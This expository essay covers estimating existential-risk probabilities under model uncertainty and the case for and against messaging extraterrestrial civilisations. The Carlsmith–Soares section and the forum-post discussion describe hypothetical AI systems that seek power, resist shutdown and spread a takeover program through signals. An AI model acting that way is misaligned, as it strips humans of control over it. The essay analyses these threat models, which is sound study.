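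The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the tournament's first 38 questions and their views on the long-term risks, so that accuracy doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI, and that four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either group's views. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, and the results may give a clearer answer.

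In the meantime, Treisman's idea about regular causes offers some guidance. Claim C, that a civilisation could cross the galaxy, rests on well-tested physics and hardly needs a record of past forecasts. For claim B, that a very capable machine would seek resources and resist shutdown, people can build a partial record by predicting how each new AI model will behave in tests and then running the tests. This would be most useful if they wrote down their predictions, with probabilities, before testing. They would still have to extrapolate from present models to much cleverer ones.

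Claim A has no track record, because nobody has ever seen a forecast about an old civilisation succeed or fail. We therefore can't tell how much more often confident people predict peace when it is coming than when it is not, so their confidence adds no evidence beyond their arguments.

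## Turning a doubtful argument into a probability, or declining to

When forecasters have no track record, we can judge their predictions only by their arguments, and an argument can be wrong in ways nobody has noticed. This doubt is usually called model uncertainty. It matters most when someone claims that a catastrophe is almost impossible or almost certain.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

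Suppose engineers calculate that a new machine has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Strictly, they have calculated the chance of a catastrophe if their argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the case where it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|flawed) × P(flawed).

X is the catastrophe, and P(X|flawed) is the probability of X if the argument is flawed. Say there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, and the risk would be 10 per cent if there were one. Then

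P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001.

The risk is about one in a thousand, a thousand times the engineers' figure of one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake, so it would hardly fall if they refined their calculation and got one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Total risk if a flaw would mean a 10% risk | Total risk if a flaw would mean a 0.1% risk |
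| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 909,000 |

There is some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious errors never get retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In 1954, the physicists who designed an American nuclear bomb expected it to explode with a force of 4 to 8 megatons. The force was 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

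P(X|flawed) is much harder to estimate. If a safety argument is flawed, we are left with the risk of catastrophe we would have estimated without it, which isn't necessarily high. For a new model of lift, that risk would be very low, because millions of lifts have run safely. For a superintelligence there are no past cases, so one careful person might choose the 10 per cent column and another the 0.1 per cent column, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

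The formula applies to real risk assessments. Before a particle collider near New York started up in 2000, physicists calculated that its chance of creating a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk. The argument did have a gap. The physicists had treated the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but anyone who looks for such evidence must live somewhere that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had run for five years, and calculated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

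*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a still smaller figure, for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40. That figure may follow from the physics he used, but nobody can be anywhere near that sure the physics is right.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that both are flawed. Mangano and Steven Giddings used several arguments in their published case for the Geneva collider's safety. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any which didn't would keep an electric charge that made them easier to stop, and that if both claims were wrong, black holes would already have been destroying dense stars. But arguments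 that share an assumption can all fail if that assumption is wrong.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not forbid everything, though some people worry that it would. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own work. If their analysis raises the estimate of a risk from one in a billion to one in a million, and there is a 90 per cent chance that their approach is wrong, the estimate should still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

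The correction also lowers confident predictions of disaster. Suppose an argument gives a 99 per cent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, but the argument has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10 per cent if it is. The overall risk is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81 per cent. That would still be a terrible risk, but the chance of survival rises from 1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

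### Chains that are too long, or cut too finely

If each step in an argument has a 90 per cent chance of holding, a four-step argument has a 66 per cent chance of holding throughout, and a ten-step argument has a 35 per cent chance.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can also make the result too low. If 90 per cent of students pass each of a course's ten exams, and the same students pass every time, a student picked at random has a 90 per cent chance of passing all ten, not the 35 per cent found by multiplying the ten pass rates. For each exam after the first, the right number to multiply by is the pass rate among students who passed all the earlier ones, which here is 100 per cent. People who estimate the steps of an argument one at a time can easily forget this adjustment.

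The best-known chain of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith used six premises to estimate the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would take power from humanity and so destroy most of its long-term potential. Nate Soares gave his own rough numbers for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

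| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Soares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outdo the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
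| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss destroys most of humanity's potential | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **69%** |

Soares argued that the method itself had lowered Carlsmith's answer. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50 per cent, and multiplying n such steps gives about 1 in 2^n whatever the subject, which is 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six. The method lowered Soares's own answers too. Even a three-step version of the argument gave him 77 per cent, which he thought was too low.

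Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. He warned that people may fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. He also wrote a three-step version, which again gave about 5 per cent, although he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent. In reply to Soares, he pointed out that some predictions deserve a low probability because they need many things to go a certain way, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack.

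As a useful check, Soares suggested writing the opposite conclusion as a chain too. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent), the technical problem is fairly easy (75 per cent) and researchers are careful and competent (60 per cent). That gives a 22.5 per cent chance of survival, whereas Carlsmith's chain implies about 95 per cent. Carlsmith correctly objected that survival doesn't strictly need all three. But if one person's two chains give such different answers, at least one of them is flawed.

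The way Carlsmith divided the argument explains only part of the gap between 5 and 69 per cent. Replacing just his numbers for the third and fifth premises with Soares's raises the result to 27 per cent. The two men disagreed about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would recover from early failures, and rearranging the premises would not settle either question.

Carlsmith was unsure of his estimate. With low and high estimates for each premise, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, partly "depending on my mood". In 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. AI has since advanced so quickly that his first premise now looks much more likely to be true. Raising that premise's probability to 95 per cent and keeping the others unchanged gives a total of 7.5 per cent.

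### Yearly risks and lasting doubts

A yearly risk of 1 per cent comes to 63 per cent over a century only if each year's risk is independent of the others.

Doubt about an argument doesn't build up in this way. Suppose the figures in the engineers' example are yearly risks and the machine runs for a century. Compounding the overall risk of one in a thousand would give nearly 10 per cent, which is too high, because the argument is either sound or flawed for the whole century. There is a 1 per cent chance that it is flawed, in which case a catastrophe is almost certain at some point. If it is sound, the risk over the century is only one in 10,000. The total is therefore about 1 per cent.

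### Why an empty galaxy should not surprise us

Replacing an uncertain quantity with a single best guess can cause an even larger error, as it did in estimates of how many civilisations there are. In full, the Drake equation that Garrett used is

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

As before, N is the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, R is the rate at which stars form, and L is how long a civilisation stays detectable. The other factors, in order, are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable.

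People usually enter a single number for each term. If the answer is large, the silence looks like a paradox, often called the Fermi paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) use a simplified example to show what goes wrong. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilisation, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. For 100 billion stars, that means an expected 100 civilisations and a chance of about 4 × 10^−44 of finding none.

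If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, and repeat this many times, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, since a few very full galaxies can produce that average even when many others are empty. For example, a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 civilisations and a 90 per cent chance of none also gives an average of 100.

Sandberg and colleagues then used ranges meant to reflect what scientists know. Their average for N was 27 million, yet they found a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Taking into account that we have found no sign of other civilisations raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The low figures are based on radio searches of nearby stars, which have covered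 very little, and the high figures on the fact that nobody seems to have settled our region.

The result depends heavily on the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Because nobody knows how life starts, Sandberg and colleagues gave its rate a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Someone who thinks chemists have narrowed it down more than that will get a smaller chance of an empty universe. But the researchers also recombined published estimates for each term, and still found about a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. We therefore can't infer from the number of stars in the galaxy that it is full of civilisations, though it may be.

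This also weakens the argument that the silence is a warning about our own future. When Sandberg and colleagues took the silence into account, their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while their median for L fell by a factor of about two at most. The silence is mainly evidence that life is rare, so it gives little support to Garrett's claim that AI destroys civilisations within 200 years.

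In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied the same approach to AI. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6 per cent, and he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent. But a decision about a single risk should use the average across the possible worlds, which can be much higher. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it is 20 per cent. The risk is then more likely than not to be below 3 per cent, but the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20, or 8.6 per cent.

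### Declining to give one number

Some people think a single probability is misleading when there is so little evidence. One alternative is an imprecise probability, a range of values with no claim about which is best. A common rule is to prefer one option to another only if it does better at every probability in the range.

Suppose a precaution would remove the risk of losing 100 units, and we will say only that the risk is between 1 and 40 per cent, as in Carlsmith's low and high estimates. The expected loss is then between 1 and 40 units. A precaution that costs half a unit is worth taking at every probability in the range, and one that costs 50 is worth taking at none. One that costs 10 is worth taking only if the risk is above 10 per cent, so the range is too wide to settle the decision. A wide range can therefore justify cheap precautions and rule out very expensive ones, but many real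 proposals fall in between.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting ignorance separately. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star and at most four do. Your "Belief" in rolling a star is therefore 1/6, and the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between them comes from the three sides you haven't seen. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

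When someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25 per cent, we can't tell how much evidence they have. They might have complete evidence, a quarter of which points to catastrophe, or only a few scraps that all point that way. The difference matters when we combine opinions. In Lohn's example, two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, the combined Belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, it is only 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule used to combine them.

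Lohn admits that the rules can give strange results and that these numbers are as hard to estimate as probabilities. His practical advice is better than the mathematics. He suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and, separately, how strong it is against one.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

To give a range of probabilities, we still have to list what might happen. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being clueless about the consequences of an action. In simple cases, such as dropping a pencil, we have no reason to think that the unforeseen effects are more likely to be good than bad, or the reverse, so we can ignore them. In complex cases we have reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them. For example, giving out malaria nets saves children, but it may change the size of the population for centuries, and there are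 serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

The problem gets worse if we haven't thought of the most important effects. If we knew what was missing from our list of possible effects, we could add it and give it a small probability. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) develops a formal model of someone who knows that their list is incomplete but can't say what is missing. In simpler models, a person can be surprised many times and still be certain each time that the latest list is complete. Anyone forecasting the behaviour of an advanced civilisation should expect their list to be incomplete, since surprises have been common even in forecasts about human inventions.

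An impartial altruist cares equally about everyone an action affects, anywhere and at any time. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that, because we can't conceive of many of an action's effects, any honest estimate of its total value is too imprecise to compare with that of another action. According to *Cluelessness*, a summary of the argument, this doesn't imply that nothing we do matters, because there are reasons to act other than impartial altruism.

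The argument was contentious enough to prompt a week of organised criticism in August, the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). People who prefer single probabilities can reply that we should lower our estimate now if we expect unknown effects to be mostly bad, and otherwise treat them as cancelling out. But having no idea which way the effects lean is different from knowing that they balance. DiGiovanni's argument is strong against claims to know an action's effect on the whole universe over billions of years, but much weaker against estimates of whether an action endangers people alive today, because that question leaves out most of the unforeseeable effects.

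### Whether governments should use extinction estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to these numbers on more practical grounds. They don't mind people making such estimates, but they think governments shouldn't rely on them. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from smaller impacts and well-understood physics, but there are no comparable cases or reliable theory for extinction caused by AI. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology rather than the kind people fear.

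That leaves the forecasters' judgment, and in the 2022 tournament the specialists' median estimate of this risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Nor can we tell from past scores who is better at judging very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. But this error would barely affect their Brier score, so it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

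Their main argument is about legitimacy. A government that limits what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and "a forecaster put the risk at 10 per cent" isn't such a reason. This seems right, and it is a good argument for publishing the reasoning behind every estimate. It less clearly supports leaving AI development alone, because people who live with a risk that others create are also entitled to know why the government thinks the risk is small enough to accept.

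Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that a policy meant to suit a range of estimates should also work at the high end.

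### "We cannot know" and "it will be fine"

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen made a cruder argument. He wrote that nobody had foreseen the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody could foresee those of AI either, and that "we should take the plunge". In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Alexander, 2023), the blogger Scott Alexander called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which is to conclude that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine.

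Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it was going to do, but nobody would take that as a reason to relax. We could think of a hundred possible outcomes, with the aliens killing everyone in only one, but that wouldn't make the risk 1 per cent, because the number of outcomes we can list doesn't determine how likely each one is.

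Base rates don't settle the matter either. None of the roughly hundred major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. That count is debatable, since some of those species probably evolved into their successors rather than being wiped out by them. Still, anyone who uses the first base rate has to explain why AI is more like an invention than a new species.

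Alexander goes too far when he says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50 per cent probability. The starship might be friendly, hostile or empty, and these can't all have a 50 per cent chance. Knowing that they exclude one another means we aren't totally uncertain, but we almost always know something of that kind about a real question, so the rule almost never applies. His own estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction was 33 per cent, based on having thought about the question for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask him to show more of his reasoning.

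They still had to weigh the risk themselves. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how public bodies assess risk, points out that when a choice can't be avoided, doing nothing is one of the options. A government that waits for more information may have good reasons, but it is still making a choice. Carlsmith remarks that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no forecast.

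Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. A government that cares only about expected cost should pay for it if the chance of the disaster is above one in a thousand. If it declines, it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it has never named a number. Real governments have other reasons to decline, such as doubts about whether the precaution would work or be fair to those who bear the cost. But if a government's own advisers put the risk between 1 and 40 per cent, it can't defend its refusal by saying that the probability is unknown, because the precaution would be worth its price anywhere in that range.

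## Deciding whether to send messages to other civilisations

Anyone with a powerful enough transmitter can send a message to the stars, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how its recipients would respond. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, puts the decision into one equation:

value of messaging = p × M − C.

Here p is the chance that another civilisation detects the message, C is the cost of sending it, and M is the expected value to humanity of the response.

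The cost is fairly easy to work out. Since p can't be negative, messaging can be worthwhile only if M is above zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that a good reply would be worth +10 to humanity and a bad one −100. If the chance of a bad reply is 5 per cent, M is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. If the chance is 10 per cent, M is −1. M is zero at about 9 per cent. Nobody knows enough about other civilisations to tell a 5 per cent chance from a 10 per cent one, so two careful people could use the same equation and reach opposite decisions.

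Haqq-Misra tries to prove that no method could find the sign of M before somebody detects a civilisation. His proof uses the halting problem, which is to find a method that can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Haqq-Misra imagines a program that stops only if it has worked out whether contact would be good or bad, and concludes that the question about contact is undecidable too. This doesn't follow, because we could also imagine a program that stops only if it has worked out 2 + 2, and addition is decidable. To prove his conclusion, he would have to show that an answer to the question about contact would solve the halting problem, which he doesn't do.

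Haqq-Misra's informal claim, which he takes from Alan Penny, is more plausible. He says that only an actual detection could settle whether contact would help or harm us. Until then, he says, people have to assume something about M, and he describes a policy for each assumption. If they assume M is negative, they don't send messages. If they assume it is positive, they send them if they can afford to. If they assume it is zero, they let anyone send messages at their own expense until somebody detects a civilisation, and then all messaging stops while the world discusses what to do.

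Haqq-Misra calls the last policy "preliminary neutrality", but not knowing the sign of M is different from believing that M is zero. Someone who doesn't know the sign has a reason to find out more before sending a message.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices that people can't undo, such as building on wilderness. They showed that if people may learn more later, keeping the choice open brings a gain, called option value. This applies to messaging because senders can't call a signal back.

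We can add delay to the example. Suppose that a delay reduces the value of a good reply by 1, because the benefits come later. Let q be the chance that people learn during the delay which kind of reply they would get.

- Sending now is worth 4.5.
- If people wait and learn the answer, they send only if the reply would be good. This is worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55.
- If people wait and learn nothing, they send anyway. This is worth 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100, or 3.55.

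Waiting is therefore worth 3.55 + 5q, which is more than 4.5 if q is above 0.19. If the loss from delay is 3 instead of 1, q has to be above 0.57.

| Chance of a bad reply | Value of sending now | Waiting is better if (delay costs 1) | Waiting is better if (delay costs 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8.9 | q is above 0.99 | never |
| 5% | 4.5 | q is above 0.19 | q is above 0.57 |
| 10% | −1 | always | always |

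In the bottom row, sending now is worse than never sending, so people lose nothing by waiting and might learn that a reply would be good.

All these values apply only if somebody receives the message. If the chance of that is one in a million, sending now and waiting are both worth a millionth as much, and the thresholds for q stay the same. A low chance that anyone is listening is therefore a reason not to spend much on a message, but it isn't a reason to send one now rather than later.

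Delaying a message matters less the further away its recipients are. Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, calculate that if the galaxy has 10,000 civilisations, the nearest is about 2,500 light years away. A reply would then take at least 5,000 years, and waiting a century before sending would make it only 2 per cent later. A century's delay would matter much more if the recipient were 12 light years away and could answer within 25 years.

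### What people could learn first

In 2017 the science journalist Keith Cooper proposed a century of reconnaissance before anyone transmits. Large telescopes would examine the atmospheres of nearby planets for gases that living things produce. Lasers would push tiny probes to a fifth of the speed of light. The probes could reach GJ 273b, a planet 12.4 light years away, in 62 years and look for city lights or artificial structures. Cooper bets that if any planet within 50 light years has life, people will have found it by 2100.

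Most of this research would reveal whether anybody is there (p) rather than M. If a planet turns out to be lifeless, people can save the cost of sending it a message. If a probe photographs cities, people will know that the planet has a civilisation but probably won't be able to tell from the pictures how it treats strangers. Cooper expects the probes to be too small for anyone to notice. If he is wrong, the reconnaissance would itself be first contact.

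The evidence also has to be strong enough to change the decision. In the example, sending after a delay is still worthwhile unless the chance of a bad reply is above about 8 per cent, so an observation that raised that chance from 5 to 7 per cent would not change what people should do.

Detecting a signal would be more informative, especially if people could read it or watch its senders deal with someone weaker, but decades of searching have not found one. For the next few decades, q may well be below 0.19. If so, using the example's middle figures, option value wouldn't justify waiting. The case for waiting is better when the targets are distant, because people can then spend centuries learning and lose little by the delay.

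### Whether we are already visible

The most common defence of METI is that silence would no longer hide us. Douglas Vakoch, who founded METI International, told Nautilus that any civilisation slightly more advanced than ours could pick up the 1950s television comedy *I Love Lucy*. On this view, a hostile civilisation already has the information it needs, so a deliberate message adds no risk.

Haqq-Misra and Busch's team, whose work the messaging company Lone Signal funded, compared how far away different signals could be noticed. The greatest distance is proportional to

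√(P × G ÷ (B × ν)),

where P is the transmitter's power, G measures how tightly the antenna focuses the signal, B is the range of frequencies that the signal occupies, and ν is its main frequency. A signal that occupies a wide range of frequencies can carry more information, but it is harder to pick out from the noise. The distances below are for a receiver with an area of one square kilometre.

| Signal | Greatest distance (light years) |
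| --- | --- |
| Arecibo's radar, single tone | 200,000 |
| Goldstone radar in California, single tone | 90,000 |
| US Air Force missile-warning radar | 60,000 |
| Steady tone of one television station | 50 |
| Arecibo's radar, wide band | 4.5 |
| Lone Signal's messages | 1.5 |
| Television and mobile phones, full signal | 0.03 |

No signal has yet travelled the largest of these distances. A radar pulse sent in 1976 is now only 50 light years away.

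Vakoch is therefore partly right. A civilisation that our signals have reached could have noticed a television station's steady tone, but it probably couldn't have watched the programme, because the full signal that carries it is much weaker. Haramia (2024), in *Intentional astrobiological signaling and questions of causal impotence*, repeats David Brin's account of a concession by Seth Shostak, a leading supporter of METI. According to Brin, Shostak accepted that nobody more than half a light year away could decipher the early broadcasts, even with a telescope a hundred times as sensitive as our best.

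The table also shows how weak some past messages were. Lone Signal's could not have been detected even at the nearest star, 4.2 light years away. According to Cooper, the physicist James Benford calculated that a message sent towards GJ 273b would be too faint for anyone there to hear. Messages this weak have added almost no risk and had almost no chance of bringing a reply. A message strong enough to bring benefits would also be strong enough to bring danger, so the weakness of past messages does not justify sending stronger ones.

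Haramia, a philosopher, examines two possible meanings of the claim that stopping METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) would make no difference. The first is that messages are too small a part of Earth's signals to matter. A message could still be the signal that somebody notices, because senders aim at planets that might have inhabitants, while radar operators aim at asteroids and missiles. The second is that others are bound to detect us anyway, but nobody knows whether this is true.

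In her view, the best version of the claim is that we can't tell in advance whether a particular message will matter, but that doesn't excuse the sender. She compares sending a message to naming a suspected terrorist on social media without good evidence. The post may go unread, or it may spread widely and ruin an innocent person's life, and the writer is responsible for taking that chance. This seems right, though it supports taking care over messages more than banning them.

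Vakoch also makes an argument that doesn't depend on detection. According to the zoo hypothesis, other civilisations already watch us and are waiting for a sign that we want to talk, so a message could bring benefits. But it could do so only by changing how they treat us, and they might treat us worse.

Cortellesi (2020), in *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, objects that the arguments against METI lead to absurd policies. For example, if being noticed is so dangerous, people should presumably switch off their most powerful radars too. Haqq-Misra and colleagues have a good answer, which is to weigh the benefits of each kind of signal on Earth. Radar finds asteroids that might hit us and warns of missiles, so it can be worth keeping even if it carries the same risk as a message. The benefit of a message is mainly the reply it might bring, so that has to be enough to justify the risk.

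### What a message might gain

Sending a message might start contact that would never happen if every civilisation only listened. Haqq-Misra describes Vakoch's suggestion that older civilisations may no longer leak radio signals and may not transmit on purpose. In that case, listening will never succeed and the younger civilisation has to transmit first. This is a real disadvantage of staying silent, but it applies over very long periods, so it doesn't show that this generation has to send a message.

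METI projects can also benefit people on Earth. One message from the Evpatoria radar in Crimea included material chosen by Russian teenagers. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think such projects get the public to consider what humanity would want to say. Much of this benefit doesn't require sending anything. The SETI Institute collected messages from around the world through its *Earth Speaks* website and studied their themes without transmitting them.

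The largest claimed benefit of sending messages is help with our survival. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that civilisations which defend one another will outcompete hostile ones and gradually fill the galaxy. He concludes that a friendly civilisation almost certainly exists within 100 light years. It might send us statistics on how young civilisations usually fail and advice on avoiding dangerous technologies. If he is right, we could lose a great deal by not sending messages.

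His near-certainty depends on a long chain of assumptions about what other civilisations want and how they spread. It is also hard to reconcile with Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's estimate of roughly even odds that we are alone in the galaxy. Even if his argument is sound, it supports searching for messages more than sending them. He expects the friendly civilisation to signal first, with an infrared laser that shines for about a day every decade or so, and to include instructions for replying. People could get the help he describes by building telescopes to look for that laser.

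*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, a forum post, proposes telling other civilisations not to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they have checked who controls the planet. The concern is that people will build a superintelligence whose goal is to spread through the universe, and that its fastest way to do so would be to send signals containing a program that takes over whoever runs it.

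The post claims that the warning could help humans too, because a machine that expects others to resist it has less to gain from seizing power. The message could also promise that civilisations will treat a machine better if it has treated its makers well, which would give it a reason to spare humans. But this works only if the machine believes that somebody will receive the message, understand it and act on it. One reader thought the warning might only make the machine hurry.

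The post suggests aiming at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, because distant civilisations would have the most time to prepare. A ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning. Goldstone's single tone could be detected 90,000 light years away with a receiver of one square kilometre. Andromeda is about 28 times further away, and the area needed grows with the square of the distance, so a receiver there would have to cover roughly 770 square kilometres, about the size of New York City. At the tone's bandwidth, the signal carries about one bit every ten seconds, so a message of 10,000 bits would take more than a day.

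Such a receiver isn't physically absurd, but the recipients would have to point it at our Sun on the right day, 2.5 million years from now. The post also notes two drawbacks. If people later build a trustworthy AI, other civilisations may still distrust its messages, and campaigning for the warning could make people who worry about AI look eccentric. The chance of success seems too small to justify much expense.

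One commenter on the post raised a different problem, noting that somebody could send the warning alone, perhaps from a private transmitter, and that a public debate would not reach agreement for years.

### When one sender decides for everyone

If many people can each send a message, the most optimistic of them decides whether humanity sends one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study this problem. They assume that everyone involved wants what is best for all and differs only in judging what that is. If an action is in fact harmful, and each of N people has a probability e of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

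1 − (1 − e)^N.

If ten people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. Adding more well-meaning people raises it further. Bostrom and colleagues' examples include Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits on his Australian land in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

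The 65 per cent figure assumes that people make mistakes independently. METI's supporters read the same papers and attend the same meetings, so they may tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten were always right or wrong together, the chance would fall back to 10 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each can demand a stronger case for acting, because their own view matters only if everyone else has decided against it. They can also agree to let the group decide. If the ten people vote and act only when at least six are in favour, the chance of a wrong decision falls from 65 per cent to about one in 6,800, again assuming independent mistakes.

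In 1974 a large group of biologists in the United States agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause lasted until February 1975, when they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California, and the research resumed. This group restraint worked partly because the pause had a purpose and an end.

The curse also applies to vetoes. If a message would be good for humanity, and any one of ten people can block it, the same formula gives a 65 per cent chance that someone wrongly blocks it. The United Nations committee on outer space works by consensus, so a rule that nobody may transmit without its approval would have this fault. A majority vote avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that giving votes only to those able to transmit would leave out people who decided against building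 a transmitter because they thought messaging was wrong. It would also leave out almost everyone a message might affect.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" takes seriously the objection that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The paper's reply is that people may remember the successes of such dissenters better than the failures. Acting alone is also harder to defend when sending a message to other civilisations, because nobody may learn the result for thousands of years, whereas the public could judge Ellsberg's leak within weeks.

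Vakoch calls international consultation "almost impossible to enforce". He is probably right about small dishes, but their signals are the least likely to reach anyone. Cooper notes that few transmitters other than military radars and large observatories are powerful enough to matter. These are mostly owned by governments and public bodies, which can refuse requests to send messages. This control may not last if powerful transmitters become cheap.

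### How much precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting when harm is possible but unproved. Under a weak form, adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" about a threat of serious or irreversible damage is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A strong form forbids an action until whoever wants to take it has shown that it is safe.

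The strong form of the precautionary principle would rule out METI, because nobody can show that it is safe. The usual objection, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made against the principle in general, is that holding back can also be dangerous. If contact might save humanity, nobody can show that silence is safe either, so the principle forbids both choices. Haqq-Misra notes that Korbitz (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, also doubts how far the principle can support a ban on messaging.

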